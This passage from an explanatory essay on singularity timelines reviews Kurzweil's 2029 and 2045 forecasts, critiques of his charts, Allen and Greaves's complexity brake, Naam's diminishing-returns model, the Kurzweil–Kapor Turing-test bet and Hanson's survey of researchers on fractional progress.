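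The supercomputer forecast was nearly right, since Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations a second in 2011. The forecasts for cheap machines were too early. In late 2022 Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,600 and did about 80 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or 660 trillion of the low-precision kind that AI uses. Per $1,000, that is between 1/400 and 1/50 of what Kurzweil forecast for 2023 in his 2001 essay. It is still enough to match a brain at the bottom of his range, if low-precision calculations count. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training neural networks on text, with almost no help from brain scans. If machines do match people by 2029, Kurzweil's date will be right, although he expected the software to come from studying the brain.

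### Sixteen years from human-level AI to the singularity

Kurzweil calls human-level AI "just the precursor" to the singularity. He expects something like Good's intelligence explosion to follow, but he gets his date by comparing the computing capacity that industry produces each year with the capacity of all human brains, not by calculating how fast machines would improve themselves. He puts the capacity of all human brains at 10^26 calculations a second (ten billion brains at 10^16 each). AI Impacts reconstructed this reasoning from his book.

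| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing per year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| New computing capacity per year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times greater |

Kurzweil decided that the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity, and that a billionfold excess would. That decision accounts for most of the sixteen years. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason why the events of the 2030s would not be a profound transformation, and suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. The calculation also counts only the hardware made in a single year, but it should count all the hardware in operation, though the two amounts are probably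 similar if machines last only a few years.

The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. The computing that $1,000 buys must double every five months to go from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations a second between about 2032 and 2045. Elsewhere Kurzweil gives a higher starting point, a thousand brains' worth for $1,000 by 2030, which still requires a doubling every eight months. If $1,000 had bought 10^16 calculations a second in 2020, as he expected, and the amount then doubled every year, it would reach 10^26 in 2053. If it doubled every two years, it would reach that level in 2086. The threshold matters less, but if a millionfold excess were enough, the singularity would come six or seven years earlier at the pace Kurzweil assumed.

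Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by 2029 for human-level intelligence and for artificial general intelligence, another common name for AI with a person's range of abilities. What is predicted for each date has changed a little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the 2029 claim is that AI will do everything any human can do, a much harder test than holding a convincing conversation. For 2045, his publisher, Penguin, describes people connecting their brains to AI and increasing their intelligence a millionfold. The 2005 figure was a billion, though it compared new machines with all human brains.

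In 2005 Kurzweil thought technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. In his 2024 book, as quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he writes that "we are finally getting to the steep part". The position of that part depends on the scale of the chart, as does the position of his "nearly vertical phase".

### The chart of paradigm shifts

Both dates rest on trends in computing and brain research. Kurzweil also argued that discovery in general is accelerating, using a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life through the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows the number of years since each event, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next one. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the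 World Wide Web came only fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten, and the events lie close to a straight line.

Kurzweil says that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Like his 25-year figure for nanotechnology, this matches the arithmetic if each doubling happens all at once at the start of the decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years.

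Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events. The chart includes primates and early humans because people descend from them. Someone could equally well mark the divisions in the family tree that lead to the cow, and the resulting chart would match Kurzweil's countdown for its first few billion years.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired* founding editor Kevin Kelly argued that Kurzweil's axes themselves produce the straight line. Suppose a historian lists one great event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The events may be spaced this way only because the historian knows more about recent events and thinks them more important. Part of the chart must also be empty, because the next event after one 10,000 years ago can't have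 come more than 10,000 years later.

Such a line implies that the gaps shrink to zero at the present day. Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, demonstrated this in September 2005 by extending Kurzweil's line to the present, which put the singularity in that year. Kelly added that a similar chart drawn in Benjamin Franklin's time would have put the singularity then. The line describes hyperbolic growth like von Foerster's, except that the date at which growth becomes infinite depends on when the chart is drawn.

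Kurzweil answered Drum by email and Kelly in his 2006 response. He agreed that a line on two logarithmic axes can't be extended into the future, and wrote that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. For forecasting he preferred a chart of how long people took to adopt inventions, from the telephone to the mobile phone, plotted against ordinary calendar years. He also agreed with Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he argued that the effect on the world changes. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. A decade later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks the same on a logarithmic chart, but the consequences were far greater. This is a reasonable defence of his idea of the singularity, but it requires someone to choose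 the level at which growth counts as transformative.

Kurzweil had already answered the charge of arbitrary selection in his 2005 book. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differed in their events and dates, so the points were more scattered, but they followed the same trend. This makes it hard to argue that Kurzweil picked events to suit his conclusion. It doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because people looking back from the same century can share a bias towards recent events. The lists also weren't fully independent, since the physicist Theodore Modis supplied two of them.

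The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubted that daily life was changing any faster. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, television and nuclear weapons, and it is far from obvious that anyone born later has seen more. This is an impression too, but it is a reason to look for a measure that doesn't depend on which events an author remembers best.

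### Huebner's count of innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, tried to measure the rate of innovation in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 innovations since the end of the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. He also divided US patents by the country's population and found a peak in 1915.

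Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people have already found, leaving the twigs to fill in. He estimated from a fitted curve that humanity had already made about 85 per cent of the innovations it ever would, and that innovation per person would fall to its Dark Ages level in 2024. He stressed that he wasn't predicting a new Dark Age, because there would be far more people to innovate.

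That qualification greatly affects the date of a singularity. The world had roughly half a billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005. Seven innovations a year per billion people would mean about four in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, a more than tenfold increase with no change in the rate per person. If the singularity requires a fixed number of discoveries, its date depends on the yearly total. The decline in discoveries per person matters once population stops growing, or if each discovery keeps requiring more people.

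Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, the same complaint critics had made about his own chart. The list counts the steam engine and a minor instrument equally, and it probably misses recent work whose importance nobody has recognised yet, which would make innovation appear to decline near the end even if it had not. Patent counts don't depend on a historian's judgement, but they do depend on law and business strategy. The fall in patents per person has also reversed. In 2019 US residents received about 167,000 patents for inventions, or about 500 per million people, compared with roughly 400 per million around 1915. Companies may be patenting smaller inventions than before, but Huebner's patent curve did not keep falling as he expected.

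### Modis's logistic curve

Modis had studied the same kind of milestones as Kurzweil and reached the opposite conclusion. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang and merged related events into 28 "canonical milestones". Kurzweil reproduced them in his book as further evidence of acceleration.

To turn dates into a quantity he could forecast, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years thus adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and preferred the logistic, partly because it matched the data better and partly on grounds of common sense. On that curve, change was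 fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow afterward.

Modis dated the latest milestone, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, to about 1995. On the exponential curve, the next milestones should arrive in quick succession, while on the logistic curve they should arrive around 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), Modis reported that the exponential trend implied five new milestones by then, but he found none.

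This is one of the few direct tests of accelerating discovery, and the exponential curve did badly. But Modis himself judged whether anything since 1995 was as important as the origin of life or the invention of agriculture, and he had predicted that nothing would be. The importance of the milestones on the original lists had also had decades or more to become clear. Someone else might count AI systems that hold conversations and write software as a new milestone. That would still leave the exponential trend four milestones short in 2022, but the new milestone would have come about a decade earlier than Modis predicted.

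### "Later" and "never"

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. He thought Kurzweil and Moravec mixed sound ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them, and he complained that other scientists laughed at the subject instead of examining it. Two years later he told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity might happen someday, but that life and intelligence were far more complex than its supporters believed, so he doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries. He changed his mind about the timing in the 2020s.

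His comment appeared in June 2008 with a special report on the singularity that Glenn Zorpette introduced. Several well-known respondents rejected the idea, but they were rejecting different things.

Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted that a singularity would happen, at least for a long time. He admitted that he wasn't sure why, but pointed out that human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands for manipulating the world. Machines with better intellects might still lack these other abilities. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection), had long argued that faster hardware would not provide the missing theory of how to build intelligent programs. That is a reason to expect a delay until somebody finds the theory.

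The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He said that being able to imagine a future, such as one with domed cities and jet-pack commuting, doesn't make it likely. He also denied that processing power alone solves problems. He argued that believers have no evidence, but he didn't prove that a singularity can't happen.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and then turned to brain theory, said the singularity would never happen if it meant Good's feedback loop, in which machines design smarter machines and intelligence grows at a runaway pace. He thought intelligence depends on training and experience, which take time however good the design is. But he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so he disagreed with Kurzweil less than Hofstadter did about whether machines would soon surpass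 people.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a position close to Hofstadter's in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post about Kurzweil's book. He accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains within a century, but he thought this less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did, and he didn't think the possibility justified neglecting war, poverty or disease.

*IEEE Spectrum* also made the believers look more certain than they were. It labelled the philosopher Nick Bostrom a "true believer" who expected the singularity within thirty years. In an online comment, Bostrom pointed out that the same feature quoted him giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, which was then 25 years away.

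Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, had pointed out that exponential trends can hold without bringing the results forecasters expect. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that automation would remove the drudgery from life and let the government pay every American a comfortable income, worth $30,000 to $40,000 in the money of the day. Technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, but the payments never came. Lanier's list of possible reasons includes public rejection of nuclear energy and the way established systems lock out better ones.

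### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000 for charity, to go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, feeling emotions and living among other people. He could imagine a machine with perfect recall winning a quiz show, but not one with an imagination that matched everything people can do.

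The Turing test needs strict rules because Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, didn't fix the length of the conversation or the expertise of the judges. Kurzweil (2002) sets out such rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text message for two hours each, a total of 24 hours per trial. The people may not use computers or brain implants to improve their answers, and all the candidates may invent their life stories.

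The computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Each session has at least three trials. Kurzweil can ask for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it.

Shorter tests have produced several claims of success. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and didn't claim the money. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report a much stronger result. Judges chatted for five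 minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. A two-hour test with a determined judge would give a machine many more chances to make a mistake.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet. By late 2025, 525 forecasters had answered, and together they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. The bet is still open in December 2026, and unless it is settled sooner, the final session will take place in 2029.

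## Paul Allen's case that discovery slows as problems deepen, 2011

Huebner and Modis had tried to measure whether discovery was slowing. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, gave a reason why it should slow in the field that a singularity depends on. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Allen knew something of the field, having founded a brain research institute in Seattle in 2003. He and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it was a very long way off.

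### The argument

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks the article into premises. In condensed form they are:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. Researchers can get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience. This is unlikely, because science advances irregularly and each advance tends to uncover something more complicated.
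4. Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially either.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and the same obstacles slow it down.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves stated the second premise more strongly than this. In a passage the blogger Al Fin quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that people had only begun to gain that understanding. On that view, even engineers who ignore the brain must wait for a theory of how thinking works.

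The argument implies a date after 2045 because Kurzweil's date depends on discovery accelerating. Suppose the remaining scientific work is measured in years of progress at the 2011 pace. If the pace doubles every decade, as Kurzweil said it did for paradigm shifts, scientists will complete about 138 years' worth by 2045. They will complete 34 years' worth if the pace stays constant, and about 20 if it halves every twenty years. If 100 years' worth remains, they will finish by 2045 only in the first case.

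Allen and Greaves denied the acceleration but didn't estimate how much work remained, so they couldn't calculate a date. John McCarthy estimated the number of discoveries needed, at two Newtons and three Einsteins, but not how quickly they would come. Allen and Greaves came closest to giving a date in their last line, where they expected that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

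AI Impacts objects that slow progress and a long way to go don't rule out arriving by a particular year. It also thinks the article offers too little evidence for its claims about the pace of brain science and AI, and calls for comparable measures of both.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves called a pattern they saw in the study of natural systems the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper, they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways, so each advance in understanding takes more work than the last.

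In excerpts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they also describe research on the brain, nuclear fusion and cancer as slow laboratory work with occasional, unpredictable flashes of insight. This irregularity makes the date of a singularity uncertain in both directions, since an insight might come early, so only the complexity brake gives a reason to expect a late date.

Allen and Greaves's examples from neuroscience included long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between nerve cells that are active together; neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself; and the discovery that cells in the cortex form columns. Nobody could have predicted when these findings would come, and each made scientists revise ideas they had thought settled. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the article's claim that the closer researchers look at the brain, the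 more variation they find among its neurons. A computer chip is easier to understand because its billions of transistors are identical. Allen and Greaves thought the brain's complexity would eventually stop slowing discovery, since a brain has a finite number of neurons, but not in the foreseeable future.

The neuroscientist David Linden had made a similar case a few months earlier. Cannon (2011) reports in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that Linden thought Kurzweil's predictions were feasible but too early, because understanding of the brain was growing only linearly.

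In AI, Allen and Greaves pointed to programs that did one thing well and failed outside it. A program that played excellent chess couldn't use its skill in other games. The best programs for medical diagnosis held detailed knowledge of the body but couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Allen and Greaves suggested that this was because AI researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and hoped to combine them into something general, whereas children first acquire general knowledge of the world and then refine it for particular subjects.

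### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), published in the same magazine a week later, Kurzweil first complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen's article cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay, and Kurzweil had written the book specifically to answer critics who said that software was not advancing or that the brain was too complicated.

Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law. Kurzweil replied that most scientific laws describe the combined result of many smaller events. Thermodynamics describes how a gas behaves even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he argued that the overall trend in computing is likewise predictable even though no single project is. The comparison suits chips better than brain science. The price of computing reflects thousands of small improvements,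 so their irregularities average out. This happens much less in a field whose progress depends on a few rare insights.

Allen and Greaves had also said that laws of accelerating progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil thought they were confusing a single method, such as the vacuum tube, with the longer trend that continues when engineers replace it. His argument supports his forecast for hardware, where he had a century of data on price and speed, but he had no comparable data on the understanding of cognition.

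On software, Kurzweil cited a report by President Obama's science advisers, which described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that software does improve, but it concerns a problem that mathematicians had already defined exactly. Allen and Greaves had objected that nobody could yet say what the software of a mind should do.

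Kurzweil also used his argument about the size of the genome against the claim that every neural circuit is unique. Unique circuits would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, far more than the genome holds, so he concluded that the brain's design must be repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex alone. PZ Myers's reply that the genome is not a blueprint applies here too. Kurzweil accepted that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain, but said the same is true of AI systems.

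Kurzweil denied that he had ever proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding it. He said scientists would need to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and engineers would then borrow the methods they found. He and his critics agreed that understanding the brain would be important but disagreed about how soon it would come. He also said that much of the progress in AI had been made without this understanding, but he saw brain research as a way to speed up AI.

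Kurzweil attributed his critics' doubts to what he called "scientist's pessimism". He argued that researchers struggling with the next step can't imagine the tenth, just as chip engineers who found it hard to make features five microns wide thought features below one micron were absurd. Al Fin thought this kind of reasoning was fallacious, because past success with hard problems doesn't guarantee success with all later ones.

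### Copying a brain without a theory of it

Robin Hanson criticised a different part of Allen's case, the claim that nobody can copy a brain without understanding it. *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong discussion at the time, mentions his criticism of Allen's reasoning, and commenters there discussed what a working copy would require. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson lists three requirements for emulating a brain: a sufficiently detailed scan, good models of how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs, and a fast enough computer. He does not include a theory of how the cells together produce thought. Similarly, an engineer can run an old program on a new machine by imitating the old machine's chip, without knowing how the program works.

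Cannon (2011) made the same objection more broadly in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. Scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand, so they might build a superior mind before they could explain one.

Allen and Greaves had anticipated this with a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. They said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how everything functions together. Hanson's requirement for cell models partly answers the objection, since good models would include how each part behaves, but it leaves open how hard those models are to get. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and 25 years later, when Allen and Greaves wrote, nobody had turned it into a simulation that behaved like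 the worm. The diagram lacks the strength of each connection and how that strength changes. One of the LessWrong commenters, who was studying such wiring diagrams, also thought this information very important.

That commenter saw nothing prohibitively difficult for engineers in the next 25 years. Mapping has advanced a long way since then, and in 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, so mapping is still far from bypassing the complexity brake.

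### Naam's square rule

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who had worked at Microsoft, made a similar argument mathematically in February 2014, in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. His main point, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), was that the singularity isn't twenty years away. Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and the work is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing. He thought designing minds was probably this kind of problem too.

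Suppose the effort needed to design a mind of intelligence N is proportional to N squared:

effort = N²

Suppose the whole team that builds the first AI has an intelligence of 1, and the AI has an intelligence of 2, so it does twice as much design work in the same time. Two units of work are enough to design a mind with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4. The AI can therefore design a successor only about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, and no explosion follows.

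But the rule also applies to the team. One unit of work would have given them a mind of intelligence 1, so they must have done four units to reach 2. If the AI works for as long as they did, it can do eight units and reach √8, or about 2.8, well above its own level of 2. Naam's figure of 70 per cent depends on giving the AI a quarter of the time its makers had.

In his second post, he starts from the more generous assumption that a designer of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. If every designer has the same time and equipment, the successive minds are as follows.

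| Effort rises with | First designer | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Fourth AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
| N squared | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| N cubed | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Each AI improves on the one before, but under the square and cube rules the gains shrink toward nothing. Naam reported the same pattern in a spreadsheet made by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which almost any rule harsher than simple proportion prevented a runaway. The power of N measures the strength of the complexity brake, but neither Naam nor Allen had data to estimate it. Naam noted that the model leaves out the faster hardware that would arrive over time, although it includes any hardware the AI designs for itself.

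William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, published a friendly rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014). He compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more detailed answer in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He points out that an AI need never produce a successor worse than itself, because copying itself takes almost no work. The copies can also work on the next design, so the assumption that computing power is fixed no longer holds. Under the square rule, doubling intelligence takes four times as much work. An AI with twice the intelligence works twice as fast, so two copies of it can do that work in the original time. Intelligence can then keep doubling each round, as long as the number of copies doubles too. Somebody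 must still supply the machines, and more intelligent AIs may each need more of them, so the limit moves from design to the supply of computing.

Gwern also rejects the demand for "escape velocity", because neither Good nor Vinge said that intelligence must grow for ever. Improvement that stops well above the human level would be enough to change the world. Even the limit of 4 in the table means an AI four times as capable as the whole team that built the first one. He adds that brains already show diminishing returns. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and, in his view, far less than 113 times the intelligence, yet the difference was enough for people to take over the planet.

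His last argument is that proofs that a problem is hard usually cover exact answers in the worst case, while practical work often needs only a good approximation in a typical case. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, illustrates this. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, by learning from known structures instead of simulating all the physics. It did far better than the computation needed for an exact simulation would have suggested, though it didn't solve every problem in chemistry.

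### Language models and the missing theory

Learning from examples also got around Allen and Greaves's main obstacle. In 2012, a year after their article, a neural network trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The basic idea was old, but according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a shortage of computing power had limited tests of early learning machines such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron in the 1960s, when Kurzweil was starting out.

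Large language models came from applying the same approach to text. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Its designers choose the structure of the network, the data and the amount of computing, but they don't build in a theory of how people think. The models converse, write software and answer questions on thousands of subjects, and their makers can explain only part of how they do it.

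This undermines the premise that scientists must understand cognition before engineers can build advanced software. Engineers built useful steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and AI engineers have likewise moved ahead of the science of cognition. Cannon was right that people could build what they didn't understand, although he expected them to do it by scanning brains. Kurzweil's remark that learning adds information to AI systems has held up better than his plan to borrow methods from the brain.

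Allen and Greaves's diagnosis of AI's narrowness has also held up better than their forecast. They observed that children acquire general knowledge first and then specialize, and that AI systems did not. Language models now follow that order, acquiring general knowledge before their makers train them further for particular uses, and developing them this way did not require a theory of cognition.

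Allen and Greaves were right that better hardware isn't enough. Researchers also had to invent better ways to build and train networks, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Faster chips running the programs of 2011 would not have produced the same result. But more computing accounted for more of the progress than Allen and Greaves allowed. They were also right that a detailed theory of the brain would be slow to arrive, since nobody has one yet.

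Language models succeeded without a deep understanding of the brain, so their success is not evidence against a complexity brake in brain science. Whether AI research faces a similar brake is a separate question, which economists later approached by measuring how much improvement each unit of research effort yields.

The only remaining part of the case for a date after 2045 is the premise that AI research is too far from building a mind from scratch. The weaknesses that Allen and Greaves offered as evidence have gone. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single method, though with a separate network for each, and a language model that answers medical questions can also explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. Someone could still argue that further progress requires a theory of cognition, even though the progress so far did not.

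## Estimates from the share of the distance covered, 2012 to 2020

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that discovery was not speeding up, but they never estimated how much of it remained. In August 2012, ten months after their article appeared, Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers who had worked in one subfield for about twenty years what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether its progress was speeding up. AI Impacts calls this share fractional progress. Dividing it by the number of years gives a rate of progress, which gives an estimated date for reaching human-level ability.

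### The veterans' answers

Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and he started asking after he went back to a conference in his old specialty, the use of probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated about 27 per cent of its sentences true, and thought about 8 per cent described something important in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem that was still far from solved.

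A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with his guess of 5 to 10 per cent. He kept asking researchers the question at conferences, workshops and private events until 2017, and added each answer to his original post.

| Year | Researcher | Field | Share covered in twenty years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference colleagues | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
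| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
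| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
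| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years only |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys many rules at once, such as a school timetable without clashes. Faltings and Kautz both said that computers had reached human level at it twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave no percentage of his own in 2014 but agreed with Cardie and Faltings. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that computers still had far to go in answering deeper questions.

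Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Without that rule, people could have redefined a field around whatever had gone well and reported excellent progress.

Nobody had noticed any acceleration in 2012, and the summary that opens AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one case, in Dollar's field, the slowest. By 2017 four people had reported acceleration, and three of them placed it within the previous five years, when neural networks were spreading through AI. The choice of period also matters. Hanson saw steady progress in his own field over twenty years but a slowdown over thirty, because the longer period included a large advance, Judea Pearl's 1988 book on reasoning with probabilities.

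### From a share to a date

If a field covers a share f of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ f years at the same pace. Subtracting the twenty years already worked gives

years left = 20 × (1 − f) ÷ f

At a constant pace, a field that covered 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years to cover the rest. It would need another 180 years if it had covered 10 per cent, and 80 if it had covered 20 per cent. Hall's answer of under 1 per cent implies more than 1,980 years for computer-assisted training.

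The formula assumes that the pace never changes. A field that covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years moved at an average of 0.25 percentage points a year and has 95 points left. If its pace starts at 0.25 points a year and then doubles every ten years, the progress made after t years is

0.25 × (10 ÷ 0.693) × (2^(t ÷ 10) − 1)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This reaches 95 points when 2^(t ÷ 10) is about 27, which takes 4.8 doublings, or 48 years. The same calculation for other shares and another doubling time gives the following results.

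| Share covered in twenty years | Years left at a constant pace | If the pace doubles every ten years | If the pace doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 71 | 41 |
| 5% | 380 | 48 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 38 | 23 |
| 20% | 80 | 27 | 18 |

Hall's and Cardie's answers give estimates about 1,900 years apart if the pace is constant, and 44 years apart if it doubles every ten years. The assumption about acceleration therefore matters far more than the percentage that Hanson's survey focused on.

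People might also fail to notice an acceleration of this size. If a field had covered 5 points in two decades while its pace doubled every ten years, it would have covered 1.7 points in the first decade and 3.3 in the second. Someone who could only estimate the total at "5 to 10 per cent" could easily call that steady progress. But the field would be moving at nearly half a point a year by the end, and would need only 39 more years if the doubling continued, a tenth of what the constant pace implies.

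### The 372-year extrapolation and the 2016 survey

AI Impacts extrapolated each answer Hanson had collected separately and found a median of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. Mitchell's answer alone gives the same date, because her estimate of 5 per cent left 380 years to go in 2012, and eight of those had passed by 2020.

The calculation assumes that AI will keep progressing at the average rate people have seen so far, and that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thought the second assumption too optimistic. In *The Age of Em* he estimated that half the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries, and he expected a broadly capable AI to take longer because it would need most of them. It could also take less time if a few fast-moving subfields were enough.

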